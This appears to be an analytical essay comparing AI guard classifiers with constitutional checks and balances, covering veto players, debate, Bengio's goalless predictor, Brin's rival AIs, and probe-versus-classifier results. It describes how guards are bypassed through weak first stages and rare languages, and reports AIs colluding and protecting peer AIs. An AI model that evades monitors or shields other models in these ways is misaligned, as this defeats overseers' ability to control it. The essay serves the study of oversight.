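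Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10, the guard's rule is set at 8, and the developer wants 5. The developer proposes a new rule, and a veto player can accept it or keep the old one. Each prefers the rule closer to what it wants, and the veto player accepts the new rule if the two are equally close.

A veto player who also wants 5 lets the developer move all the way to 5. One who wants 7 is exactly as happy with 6 as with 8, since both are one step away, so it accepts nothing below 6. The developer proposes 6 and gets it. In general, if the veto player wants some point v between 5 and 8, it accepts anything from 2v − 8 up to 8, and the new rule will be

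max(5, 2v − 8)

| What the veto player wants | What it accepts | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5, the same as the developer | 2 to 8 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 only | 8 |
| Nothing in particular | Anything | 5 |

A veto player who wants 6 disagrees with the developer but doesn't affect the result. The developer never offers 6, and the veto player accepts 5 because it is better than 8. With these numbers, anyone who wants 6.5 or less makes no difference to the new rule. A safety officer who is only slightly more cautious than the chief executive may therefore hold a real veto without changing the rule.

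In the general form of absorption, a new veto player has no effect because an existing one already refuses everything the newcomer would refuse. For example, if an outside regulator who wants 7 already has a veto, adding a veto player who wants 6 changes nothing.

A guard has no preference about its own rule, so the developer can move the rule from 8 to 5. The guard can veto individual answers, but it isn't a veto player over the rule, because nobody needs its agreement to change it. After the change, the guard will block answers just as reliably, but by the looser standard. Adding ten more guards might catch more harmful answers, and so provide the kind of redundancy that Landau admired, but it would not add any veto players over the rule.

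Montesquieu noticed much the same thing in Venice. One council made the laws, another carried them out and a third judged cases. But all three drew their members from the same nobility, so they amounted to "almost one and the same power". Levinson and Pildes reason the same way about a single party that controls several branches.

The example simplifies a good deal. Real veto players bargain, and one who cares little about the guard may trade away its veto. A veto also protects only the existing rule. If the rule had started at 5, a veto player who wanted 7 could not have raised it, and one who preferred a lax rule could have blocked any attempt to tighten it. So even a guardian with strong preferences and secure tenure needs more than a veto if the rule it inherits is too weak.

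### Why neutral judges need partisans

Hamilton wrote that the judiciary "can take no active resolution whatever". A court has to wait until someone brings it a case, and then relies largely on what the two sides present. A court can work without interests of its own partly because the two sides have interests in the case.

In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explained why two partisans may gather more evidence than one neutral investigator. Suppose a decision-maker can tighten a rule, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be evidence for either change. Searching for evidence on one side takes an investigator effort K and succeeds with probability x. If the decision-maker sees evidence for only one change, she makes that change. Otherwise, she leaves the rule alone. She can't observe how hard anyone searched and can base rewards only on the decision.

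Suppose she hires one neutral investigator and promises a bonus if the rule changes. With x at 0.3, searching on one side gives him a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching on both sides gives him 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. The second search adds just 12 percentage points because whatever it finds may cancel what the first search found. He will do the second search only if the bonus is at least K/0.12, or about 8.3K. His expected pay is then 3.5K for work that costs him 2K. If x is 0.5 or more, the second search doesn't improve his chances, so no bonus will get him to do it.

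She could instead hire two advocates, one for each side, and pay each of them only if his side wins. An advocate wins if he finds evidence and his opponent does not, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of K/0.21, or about 4.8K, is enough to make him search. His expected pay is then K, which covers the cost of his search, so she gets both searches for 2K on average.

The neutral investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. If he finds evidence for both sides, he can earn the bonus by suppressing the evidence for one of them. An advocate will hide whatever hurts his own side, but his opponent is looking for that same evidence.

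This result assumes that rewards depend on the decision. A single investigator may search for evidence on both sides if the employer can pay for evidence directly or the investigator cares about the truth. The model also assumes that the two advocates have equal ability and resources, which is often untrue in real disputes.

The problem that Dewatripont and Tirole studied hardly arises in the guard's everyday work, because the exchanges come to it automatically and it needs no bonus to score them. But deciding whether the rule is too loose or too strict requires evidence that somebody has to look for. A virologist whose honest questions keep getting blocked has a reason to collect examples of false alarms, and so do the developer's commercial staff, since blocked customers may leave. Users have no similar reason to collect evidence of missed harms, because those who got a harmful answer wanted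 it. If a court is the model for a guard, the arrangement needs someone with an interest in presenting that evidence.

### Binding without a rival

A limit can also work without conflict between parties, if someone restricts his own later choices. This is called precommitment, and its classic treatment is *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the philosopher and social theorist Jon Elster. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore any order to release him. He was protecting himself from what he expected to want once he heard the song, not from a rival on the ship.

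For Elster, a decision binds a person only if it makes a later decision more likely by setting some process in motion in the outside world. A firm intention alone is not enough. Ulysses would not have bound himself by resolving to stay calm, or by tying a knot that he could undo. The rope and the wax worked because, once tied to the mast, he could not reach the rope or remove the wax from his crew's ears.

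A developer may have a good reason to do something similar. Its managers may know that they will be tempted to loosen the guard when a competitor releases a more permissive model, and they may want to rule that out in advance. For this they need a guard that their future selves can't easily alter, whether or not it has interests of its own. An ordinary guard does not meet this condition, because the company that set it up can also change it.

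A precommitment that puts a fixed cost on any change to the rule, such as a forfeited deposit, either holds completely or gives way completely. Suppose again that the rule is at 8 and the developer wants 5, but that nobody else has a veto. Moving to 5 brings the developer three steps closer to what it wants, so if the cost is worth more than three steps, the rule stays at 8. If the cost is worth only two steps, the developer pays it and moves all the way to 5, because going only part of the way would cost the same. A rival with a veto who wants 7 would instead have held the rule at 6.

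A lock strong enough to keep a developer from giving in to temptation will also delay the correction of a bad rule. When Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, he knew what the danger was and when it would be over, but a developer that locks in a rule about dangerous biology may learn a month later that the rule blocks important medical research.

Elster later became more doubtful about applying the idea to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, not themselves. Similarly, if a company's present managers lock the guard's settings against their successors, they are binding people who never chose the limit. Those successors may look for a way around it, and they may be right to do so.

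A rival, a judge and a precommitment can each restrain a developer, but they make different demands:

| Constraint | What keeps the rule from falling to 5 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Someone who wants a stricter rule refuses to agree | A preference far enough from the developer's, a veto over changes to the rule, and protection from dismissal |
| Judge | Someone finds that the change breaks a higher rule | A higher rule that the developer can't amend alone, a party to bring the case, secure tenure and pay, and people who will carry out the ruling |
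| Precommitment | An earlier decision has made the change impossible or too costly | Foresight about the temptation, and a lock that the later decision-maker can't open cheaply |

These arrangements can support each other. A judge's tenure is a kind of precommitment, because those who appointed her can't remove her when they dislike a ruling. A precommitment, in turn, often needs people to enforce it, as Ulysses needed his crew to keep him tied to the mast. The crew had no quarrel with him and no ambition to run the ship, but he could not give them orders while the Sirens sang.

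## What can a classifier have in place of ambition?

Ulysses' crew had no ambition, but they knew his original order and could see him asking for the opposite. A guard classifier has no comparable information when its developer loosens its rule. In Madison's scheme, ambition makes an official notice such a change and fight it. Researchers have proposed several partial substitutes for ambition, including opponents in training, bounties, and rival AIs with something to lose. Others think a guard is safer without any substitute.

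### A loss without a stake

During training, the guard scores an example and a program compares the score with the correct label. The usual measure of the error is the log loss. If y is 1 for a harmful example and 0 for a harmless one, and the guard gives it a score of p, then

loss = −[y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p)]

The program then adjusts the guard's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. After many examples, the score for a text comes close to the real chance that a text like it is harmful. The formula has no term for whether the developer keeps the guard, gives it more to do or acts on its scores. After training, the numbers stay fixed and the program no longer computes a loss, so a deployed guard incurs no penalty when it errs.

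One way to look for an interest is to keep the case the same and change how the decision will affect the decision-maker. A judge who needs reappointment may rule differently if she would lose her post for acquitting. An ordinary guard classifier gives the same text the same score whether its developer plans to promote or delete the classifier, because those plans are not part of its input.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use a slightly different criterion in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. On their account, a classifier trained with log loss has no goal, but one that artificially puts twice as much weight on one class has a preference.

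That matters for guards, since a developer may well count a missed harm as worse than a false alarm. Suppose it multiplies the loss on harmful examples by w. For a text whose real chance of being harmful is q, the score that minimises the expected loss is now

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w at 2, a text with a one-in-three chance of being harmful scores 0.5, so a guard that blocks everything above 0.5 blocks any text with more than a one-in-three chance. The developer could have blocked the same texts by leaving the weights unchanged and lowering the threshold to one third. The preference is therefore the developer's, about which errors are worse, and it doesn't give the guard an interest in its own future.

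### Indifferent but not neutral

Something can have no interests and still not be neutral. *Where Are the Missing Masses?* (1992), by the French sociologist Bruno Latour, gives the example of a hydraulic door closer, which does a porter's work by shutting the door behind each visitor. It gets the energy to close the door from the person who pushes it open, so small children and frail old people may not be able to get in unaided. The closer has no interest in keeping them out, but whoever chose it decided, perhaps without thinking about it, how strong a visitor has to be.

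A guard classifier with no interests of its own won't block a virologist's honest question out of hostility, but it can still block the question if the developer wrote the policy too broadly.

The classifier's indifference still has advantages. Nobody can bribe it, and fatigue doesn't affect its scores. It also has no career to advance by finding more things to forbid, whereas Madison had to worry about executives who abused their vetoes. But an attacker can still fool the classifier or try to bribe the employee who sets its threshold.

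The guard's lack of ambition matters when the developer loosens the rule, because the guard goes on scoring exactly as before. It can't notice the change or object to it, whereas a human inspector whose rejections had stopped counting would probably notice and could complain to her manager, her union or a newspaper. She might also look for problems in places nobody had asked her to inspect, which the guard can't do either.

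### An opponent in training

One substitute for ambition is to train AI systems to beat each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems take turns defending different answers to a question in short statements, and a judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and his co-authors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

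"AI Safety via Debate" supports its proposal with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time can check proposed solutions to problems in the class NP, which includes many puzzles. If two perfect players debate in front of the same judge, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class and includes working out who wins some complicated board games.

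In their first experiment, the judge was a classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. With six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate. The judge had no stake in the answer, and the players did the searching, much like Dewatripont and Tirole's paid advocates.

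Results with language models are more mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges got 88% of the answers right, up from 60% without help, and model judges got 76%, up from 48%. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than when answering directly if the debaters had information the judges lacked. On other tasks, debate helped only some of the time.

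A dishonest debater can also win by breaking its case into so many steps that its opponent lacks the computing power to find the faulty one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol in which an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent uses. Their proof relies on an assumption about the stability of the arguments and applies to an idealised game.

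Prover–verifier games come closer to how a developer might train a guard. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried one on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced the verifier and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process, and the verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds.

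A developer could train a guard the same way, against an attacking model that is rewarded for getting harmful answers past it. This would probably make a better guard, but the attacker looks for the guard's errors under the existing rule. It isn't rewarded for opposing a later change to the rule, and it may not be running by then.

Bounties do something similar with people. Anthropic offered outside testers of its 2025 guard up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. The prize gives testers a reason to report missed harms, which users lack. But if a tester has a 1% chance of success, a $15,000 prize is worth $150 to him on average, which won't pay for many hours of skilled work. As the guard improves, the prize has to grow to keep people looking. A successful attack may also be worth more to a criminal than to the developer.

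Whoever pays the bounty decides what counts as an error. A prize for jailbreaks gives nobody a reason to collect false alarms, or to prove that the developer has quietly made the guard more permissive. Somebody other than the developer would probably have to pay for that work.

### A guardrail with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks a guard's lack of ambition makes it trustworthy, whereas the discussion so far has treated that lack as a gap to fill. He and his colleagues argue that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, since both help it reach that goal. Language models may also pick up human drives by imitating human text, and rewarding them for answers that people approve of can teach them to flatter and deceive. A guard with drives of its own might let a dangerous action through to serve them.

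"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (Bengio et al., 2025) says a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (ways to act on the world). The paper's proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, have no goals, and be able to do little except report probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action breaks at least one plausible reading of the safety rules, and the system would block the action if that chance were too high.

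Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, to build such a system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the formal case for it. "Disinterested" here means that the predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. They want to get this from two features of the training:

- The training data separates "someone wrote that X is true" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it.
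- The training never rewards the predictor for what its answers cause. It learns from a fixed set of data, and nobody selects among versions of it by looking at what happened after they were deployed.

Other software then withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold α, compared with saying nothing. (The odds are the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm.) If α is log 2, for example, the system blocks any answer that more than doubles the odds. It would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, which slightly more than doubles the odds. It would release one that raises the chance from 50% to 60%, because the odds only go from 1 to 1.5. That may or may not be what we want. People, not the predictor, have to judge that, choose α, and decide what counts as harm.

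The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, Bengio and colleagues sort all the possible predictors into bands with about the same training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. (I made these numbers up.)

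They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many false all-clears that fit together, and that C stays modest because nothing in the training rewards harm. They have not backed either claim with measurements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, honest one-off mistakes or adversarial prompts. Since today's guards exist mainly to stop adversarial prompts, the theorem helps us judge whether a guard would betray us, but gives us very little information about whether a clever user could fool it.

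Another, more practical objection starts from Bengio and colleagues' claim that a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) asks why anyone would then use the untrusted AI at all.

### Rivals with names and something to lose

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, argues for almost the opposite in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023). He thinks the only thing that has ever restrained powerful people is making them compete and hold each other to account, as rival lawyers, companies and scientists do. He expects that humans will soon be too slow to catch an AI that cheats, so he would set other AIs to catch it.

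Brin thinks this can't work with AI as people usually imagine it, whether as the property of a few giant companies, as programs that copy themselves everywhere, or as one all-powerful machine. Nobody can hold a program to account if it can split into a thousand copies. He wants AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength, each with a registered name and a "soul kernel" in one piece of hardware. Anyone dealing with an AI could query its kernel to confirm its identity, and refuse to do business with an AI that had no kernel.

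The AIs would then earn rewards, such as more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources, for exposing each other's misconduct. Brin sees no need to define misconduct fully in advance, and he expects the arrangement to keep working as the AIs get smarter, since the AIs keeping watch will get smarter too. He still held this view in Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), where he asked for every AI agent to have a unique digital licence.

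This is the closest thing in the AI debate to *The Federalist 51*. The legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want to give AIs something to lose, by letting them make contracts and own property, but their aim is to make peace between humans and AIs more attractive. They argue that under present law, each side would do best by disempowering the other.

### Each proposal against the other

Bengio's worry about goals applies fully to Brin's scheme. Brin would reward successful AIs with computing power, which is what a power-seeking AI would want. These rewards would also undermine the rough equality among AIs that his scheme needs. If each success made an AI 10% more capable, ten successes would make it about 2.6 times as capable as a rival that had none. An AI rewarded for denouncing others also has a reason to frame them.

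Rivals may decide to protect each other instead. Suppose two AIs each ignore the other's cheating, which is worth g to each per round, and the arrangement survives each round with probability δ. Keeping quiet is then worth g/(1 − δ) in total, and an AI will only report its rival for a reward larger than that. The reward has to be more than 10g if δ is 0.9, and more than 100g if δ is 0.99. Brin's lasting identities could make this worse, because two parties who expect to keep meeting can trust each other to keep a bargain.

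Brin could answer that a secret is much harder to keep among fifty AIs than between two, and he would be right if the fifty really differ. Fifty copies of one model might cooperate without needing a bargain. Michael Anissimov raised another doubt about an earlier piece by Brin, which Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* quotes. He thought many possible minds would not care about an invitation to join such a system.

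Brin's case against a goalless guard is about who owns it. He wrote that one of the most worrying uses of AI is to help human elites escape accountability. A disinterested predictor would serve whoever sets α, even an owner who ignored its honest probabilities. It could still be useful to a regulator, because it should give an honest estimate if asked whether a higher α would cause harm. But the regulator has to ask, and the owner has to allow it. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical measures are not enough and also call for laws and treaties.

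I don't think Brin's AIs escape the problem of ownership either. By his account, an AI can lose its kernel if the computer's owner disavows it, and must then find another host. An AI that exposed its host would risk eviction, like a judge without tenure in Hamilton's argument. Its ambition would help only if a rival host were willing to take it in.

Bengio's approach looks better to me for a guard over users or over another model, since the developer already supplies the motive and a scheming guard would be a serious danger. For a guard over the developer, Brin is right that someone has to want to resist, but he hasn't shown that it should be the AI.

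### Branches in name

Some designers have named parts of an AI system after the branches of government. *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment* (Chang, 2025) describes the language model as the executive, a component called DIKE as the legislature, and one called ERIS as the judiciary.

DIKE learns to recognise writing styles from examples GPT-4 produces. Administrators choose which styles are acceptable, say levels 4 to 7 on a scale from hostility to warmth. When a text falls outside that range, DIKE proposes a revision and ERIS argues against it. Chang starts the debate at a "contentiousness" of 90% and divides this by a fixed number after each round, until the two are conciliatory enough to agree. Dividing by 1.5, for example, would lower contentiousness to 60%, then 40%, then 27%.

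The argument may well improve the revision. But a judge whose opposition fades on a schedule is a weak obstacle, and neither component gains or loses anything by the outcome. The administrators hold the power that matters, because they set the acceptable range. Calling DIKE the judiciary and ERIS the legislature would not change how the system works.

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) separates the branches in more than name. AI agents with different owners write rules as smart contracts, which are programs that run as written on a shared public ledger. Software carries out the rules, and humans judge disputes and punish or reward the owners. The code also limits what each branch can see and do. For example, agents that write rules can see how well the work is going but not the internal state of the software doing it, and only humans can change the most basic contracts.

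| Component | What it does | What it can lose | Who sets its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIKE | Proposes revisions | Nothing | Administrators |
| ERIS | Argues against them | Nothing | Whoever writes its instructions |
| AgentCity's producer agents | Write rules and compete for work | Deposits and reputation | Humans, through the basic contracts |
| AgentCity's clerk agents | Check proposals and turn them into code | No deposit | Humans, through the basic contracts |

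The producer agents do have a stake in getting work and being paid for it, but not in defending the powers of a branch. The same agents also write the rules and compete for the work that the rules create. Montesquieu had the same complaint about Venice. The clerks, which most resemble guards, can't vote or hold stakes. Ruan and Zhang treat electing clerks as a question for future work.

Ruan and Zhang also say that their checks make unconstitutional rules impossible, not just punishable. That is an advantage over written prohibitions, but only as far as the code captures what the constitution was meant to forbid. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, relies on permissions alone: one layer of a company's software proposes an action, another decides, and a third issues the authorisation. In Madison's terms, this design supplies constitutional means without personal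 motives. Goujon reports no empirical results.

### What a guard may inherit

So far I have assumed that a guard has no interests. That assumption is safe for a small probe, but less safe for a guard that a developer makes by fine-tuning a general language model, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku 4.5. Such a model has learned from human writing, and usually from people's approval too. Bengio and colleagues would use fine-tuned models as guardrails in the short term, but want to replace them with a system trained from scratch, because a model that imitates people might also acquire human-like agency.

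The most worrying possible substitute for ambition is what *AI Safety* (2026) calls peer preservation, in which an AI breaks safety rules to protect other AIs. The paper suggests that imitation of human drives could explain this behavior. A guard with that disposition would have an interest, but it would be an interest in protecting the model it was supposed to restrain.

Language models that grade text provide milder evidence. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that models rated their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. This looks more like a bias than a plan, but a biased guard could still be too lenient toward text from a closely related model.

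Fine-tuning may remove much of this, and a guard that outputs one score and remembers nothing between exchanges can do little to pursue a plan. A developer can also test for it by showing the guard the same harmful answer many times, sometimes attributing it to the guarded model, sometimes to a stranger, and sometimes adding that a block will lead to the model's deletion. The scores ought to stay the same. If they fell whenever a block would hurt the model, the guard would have something like a motive, but it would be no use as a check. Madison wanted officials to be ambitious for their own office, whereas this guard would be protecting the model it was supposed to check.

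## What does the guard know that others do not?

Even an unbiased guard can score only what its developer gives it as input. A classifier has no beliefs, so here a guard "knows" a fact if its score can change when the fact changes. A guard that receives only answers gives identical answers the same score whatever the user asked, so it doesn't know the question.

Developers use five main kinds of input:

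| What the guard reads | What it can know that the guarded model can't | What the model has that the guard lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | Nothing extra | The answer, as the model writes it |
| The answer alone | Nothing extra | The prompt |
| The whole exchange | Nothing extra | Its own internal computations |
| The model's activations | Signs of harm that the model computes but may not act on | Most of the detail, which a single score throws away |
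| The account's history | What the same user asked in other conversations | The full current conversation, if the guard keeps only extracts |

A guard that reads one conversation as text has no facts that the model lacks. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a prompt classifier sees the same input text as the model it protects. If the classifier spots harm better than the model does, that is because its developer trained it only for that task, while the model also has to be helpful.

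Withholding information from a guard can occasionally be useful. A user can't directly manipulate a guard that sees only the model's answers, because it never receives his instructions. But he can still get the model to word an answer so that the guard misclassifies it.

### Reading the answer in context

Suppose the same answer appears in 100 conversations, and in 10 of them the prompt gives it a harmful meaning. An answer-only guard has to block all 100 or none, so it makes either 90 false alarms or 10 misses. More training can't fix this, because the guard's input is identical in the harmful and harmless cases. An exchange classifier also reads the prompts, so it can at least in principle tell the cases apart.

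Cunningham and colleagues tested how much this matters by offering people bounties of up to $35,000 to break Anthropic's guards. The older guard had one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for answers, while the newer guard was a single exchange classifier. Testers looked for a method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. The team called a method a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

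Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older guard, or 0.01871 per thousand. Against the exchange classifier they found 2 in 226,000, or 0.00885 per thousand, which is less than half the rate. Four of the methods that got past the older guard worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one method worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

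The experiment can't separate the benefit of context from the benefit of using a more capable model to read the answers. The team gave the exchange classifier no special training. They took their existing prompt classifier and let it read the answers as well. The older guard had used a smaller model to read answers, and the change increased the compute needed to run the guard by half. The two guards also protected different Claude models, although the team didn't expect that to matter much.

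The counts are also small. If the two guards had been equally vulnerable, and the 15 vulnerabilities had fallen at random among the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about 25% of the time. The better reason to believe that context helps is that a guard that sees only the answer cannot tell identical answers apart.

### Reading the model's activations

The activations that a probe reads contain no new facts about the conversation, because the guarded model computes them from the same text. A large enough classifier could in principle work out everything in them itself. The probe can use work that the guarded model has already done, such as figuring out what a disguised request means.

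To see what this adds, Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two external classifiers that read the text, one made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from a model about a third its size. They trained all three on the same distribution of examples and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

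The team then measured how closely each pair of guards agreed, using the Spearman rank correlation, which ranks the exchanges from least to most suspicious by each guard's scores and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The probe agreed less with the Haiku classifier than the two external classifiers agreed with each other. So a different view of the conversation gave more diversity than a separate model with the same view.

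Lower agreement is useful when a system combines scores. If two scores have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has variance

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

With ρ at 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. With ρ at 0.5, it removes 25%.

A rank correlation doesn't measure ρ directly, though. It covers all exchanges, including those both guards judge correctly, and a guard could also disagree with the others just because its scores are noisy. Averaging the guards' scores gives stronger evidence. The probe and the Haiku classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone, while pairing the two external classifiers helped only modestly. The team chose the weights on the same data it used for the test, which overstates the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

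Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, says that "the probe appears to see things the external classifier can't, and vice versa". That may be right, but the probe reads Sonnet 4, which is larger than either of the models the external classifiers came from. The probe might differ from them because of the model it reads rather than because it reads activations.

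Some evidence from Google DeepMind helps with this problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, looked for requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they also simply asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether each request was harmful. Here both guards relied on the same model:

| Type of harmful request | Missed by the selected probe | Missed by the prompted model |
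|---|---|---|
| Publicly known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguises that another model wrote for the test | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The probe was better on the known jailbreaks and worse on the other two types, even though no second model was involved. These rates cover whole categories, so they don't show which individual requests both guards missed. But when the team used the probe for clear cases and the prompted model for about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error rate than either alone. The error bars were wide, and the study covered only prompts, not answers.

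### What about the model's own refusals?

Cunningham and colleagues compared guards with one another, but not with the guarded model's own refusals. We need that comparison to judge whether the guard is an independent second layer. They filtered out refusals when grading attacks, so every success in their results is a case where the model had already answered. To find out whether the guard tends to fail on the same requests as the model, they would also need the guard's scores on the harmful requests that the model refused.

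A model may answer a harmful request because it doesn't detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. A probe could catch the request in the second case, but it has little signal to use in the first.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the second kind of failure in three small open models. At the last word of the user's request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few positions later, just before the answer, they mostly grouped by whether the model would refuse. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the harm signal. A guard that the team built on the harm signal did as well as or better than Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found something similar in models that reason before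 they answer. In many poorly trained ones, the refusal signal stayed strong throughout the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the very end.

A probe can avoid some of the model's failures and share others, and the clearest example comes from tests across languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages common online, such as English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in languages rare online, such as Yoruba and Khmer. The models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests well in most of the rare languages, including some in which the model usually answered harmful requests.

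However, harmful requests received lower harm scores in the rare languages. A guard with a threshold chosen for English could therefore miss many of the requests that the model fails to refuse, because the same shift weakens both layers. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold, but a developer that tested its guard only in English would not notice that it needed one.

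*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) compares an activation-based guard with the refusals of the Llama model it reads, which is the right comparison. A developer could measure how often its own guard and model both miss a harmful request by keeping the guard's scores on every test request, including those the model refuses.

### How the parts work together

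In Anthropic's production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to an external classifier, and the system then weights the probe's raw score by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45.

Neither part has a veto. Raw scores can be any positive or negative number, so a strong enough score from one part can outweigh the other. Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a combined score above 0. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2, a classifier score below about −2.4 still clears it. If the probe gives it −1, the system blocks it only if the classifier's score is above about 1.2.

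The second classifier never receives the other 94.5% of exchanges. Anthropic believes it can detect some harms that the probe misses, but this helps only when the probe has flagged the exchange and passed it on. In their earlier work on two-stage guards, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that an attacker can bypass the stronger second stage by getting the weak first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence.

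They also found that two stages sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. They attributed this to uncorrelated errors, since the first stage prevented many of the second stage's false alarms but few of its correct catches. Using different classifiers in this arrangement therefore mostly protects harmless users from being flagged by mistake.

The production system nevertheless did well in testing. In about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours of work, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared. But one vulnerability is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the test measured the whole system, not how many harmful exchanges the probe clears by itself. The developer could estimate that number with little extra computation by sending a small random sample of the cleared exchanges to the second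 classifier.

### The price of closer access

A probe gets its advantage from being close to the model, which also makes it depend on the model. Similarly, an auditor who works from a company's own books sees far more than an outsider does, but an error in the books can become an error in her report.

Kramár and colleagues found such errors in long inputs. A standard type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of the harmful requests they placed in very long ones. A redesigned probe missed 3%, so the activations contained the information and the first probe had handled it badly. But the team also noted that language models have trouble with long inputs and many-turn conversations, so it is unsurprising that probes on their activations do too.

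Anthropic's publications disagree somewhat about how well probes withstand deliberate attacks. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's final output much more easily than its internal representations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues thought that probes might hold up worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because "they're integrated into the model being attacked". The attacks they used came from people who had not known about the probes. Anthropic later tested a system with a probe under direct attack, and it held up well, but that system also had an external classifier.

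Google DeepMind's results are less encouraging. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. On present evidence, it seems safer to treat a probe as a useful second signal than to assume it is especially hard to evade.

A probe is also specific to one model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes probes that detected harmful content well on three benchmarks while adding less than 0.2% to the size of the model. All of them ran on Llama-3.1-8B, and the study did not test them on any other model. A developer that replaces its model generally has to train a new probe, whereas an external classifier can keep reading text from the new model.

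The need for access matters most if someone other than the developer is supposed to run the guard. A regulator could run an external classifier on copies of conversations if it had the legal right to them. A probe uses the most detailed information but is the hardest guard to run independently of the developer, because it needs the model's activations, which only the developer can supply unless it publishes the model. The regulator would also have to trust that the activations were genuine and came from the model that customers actually use.

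### What one conversation can't show

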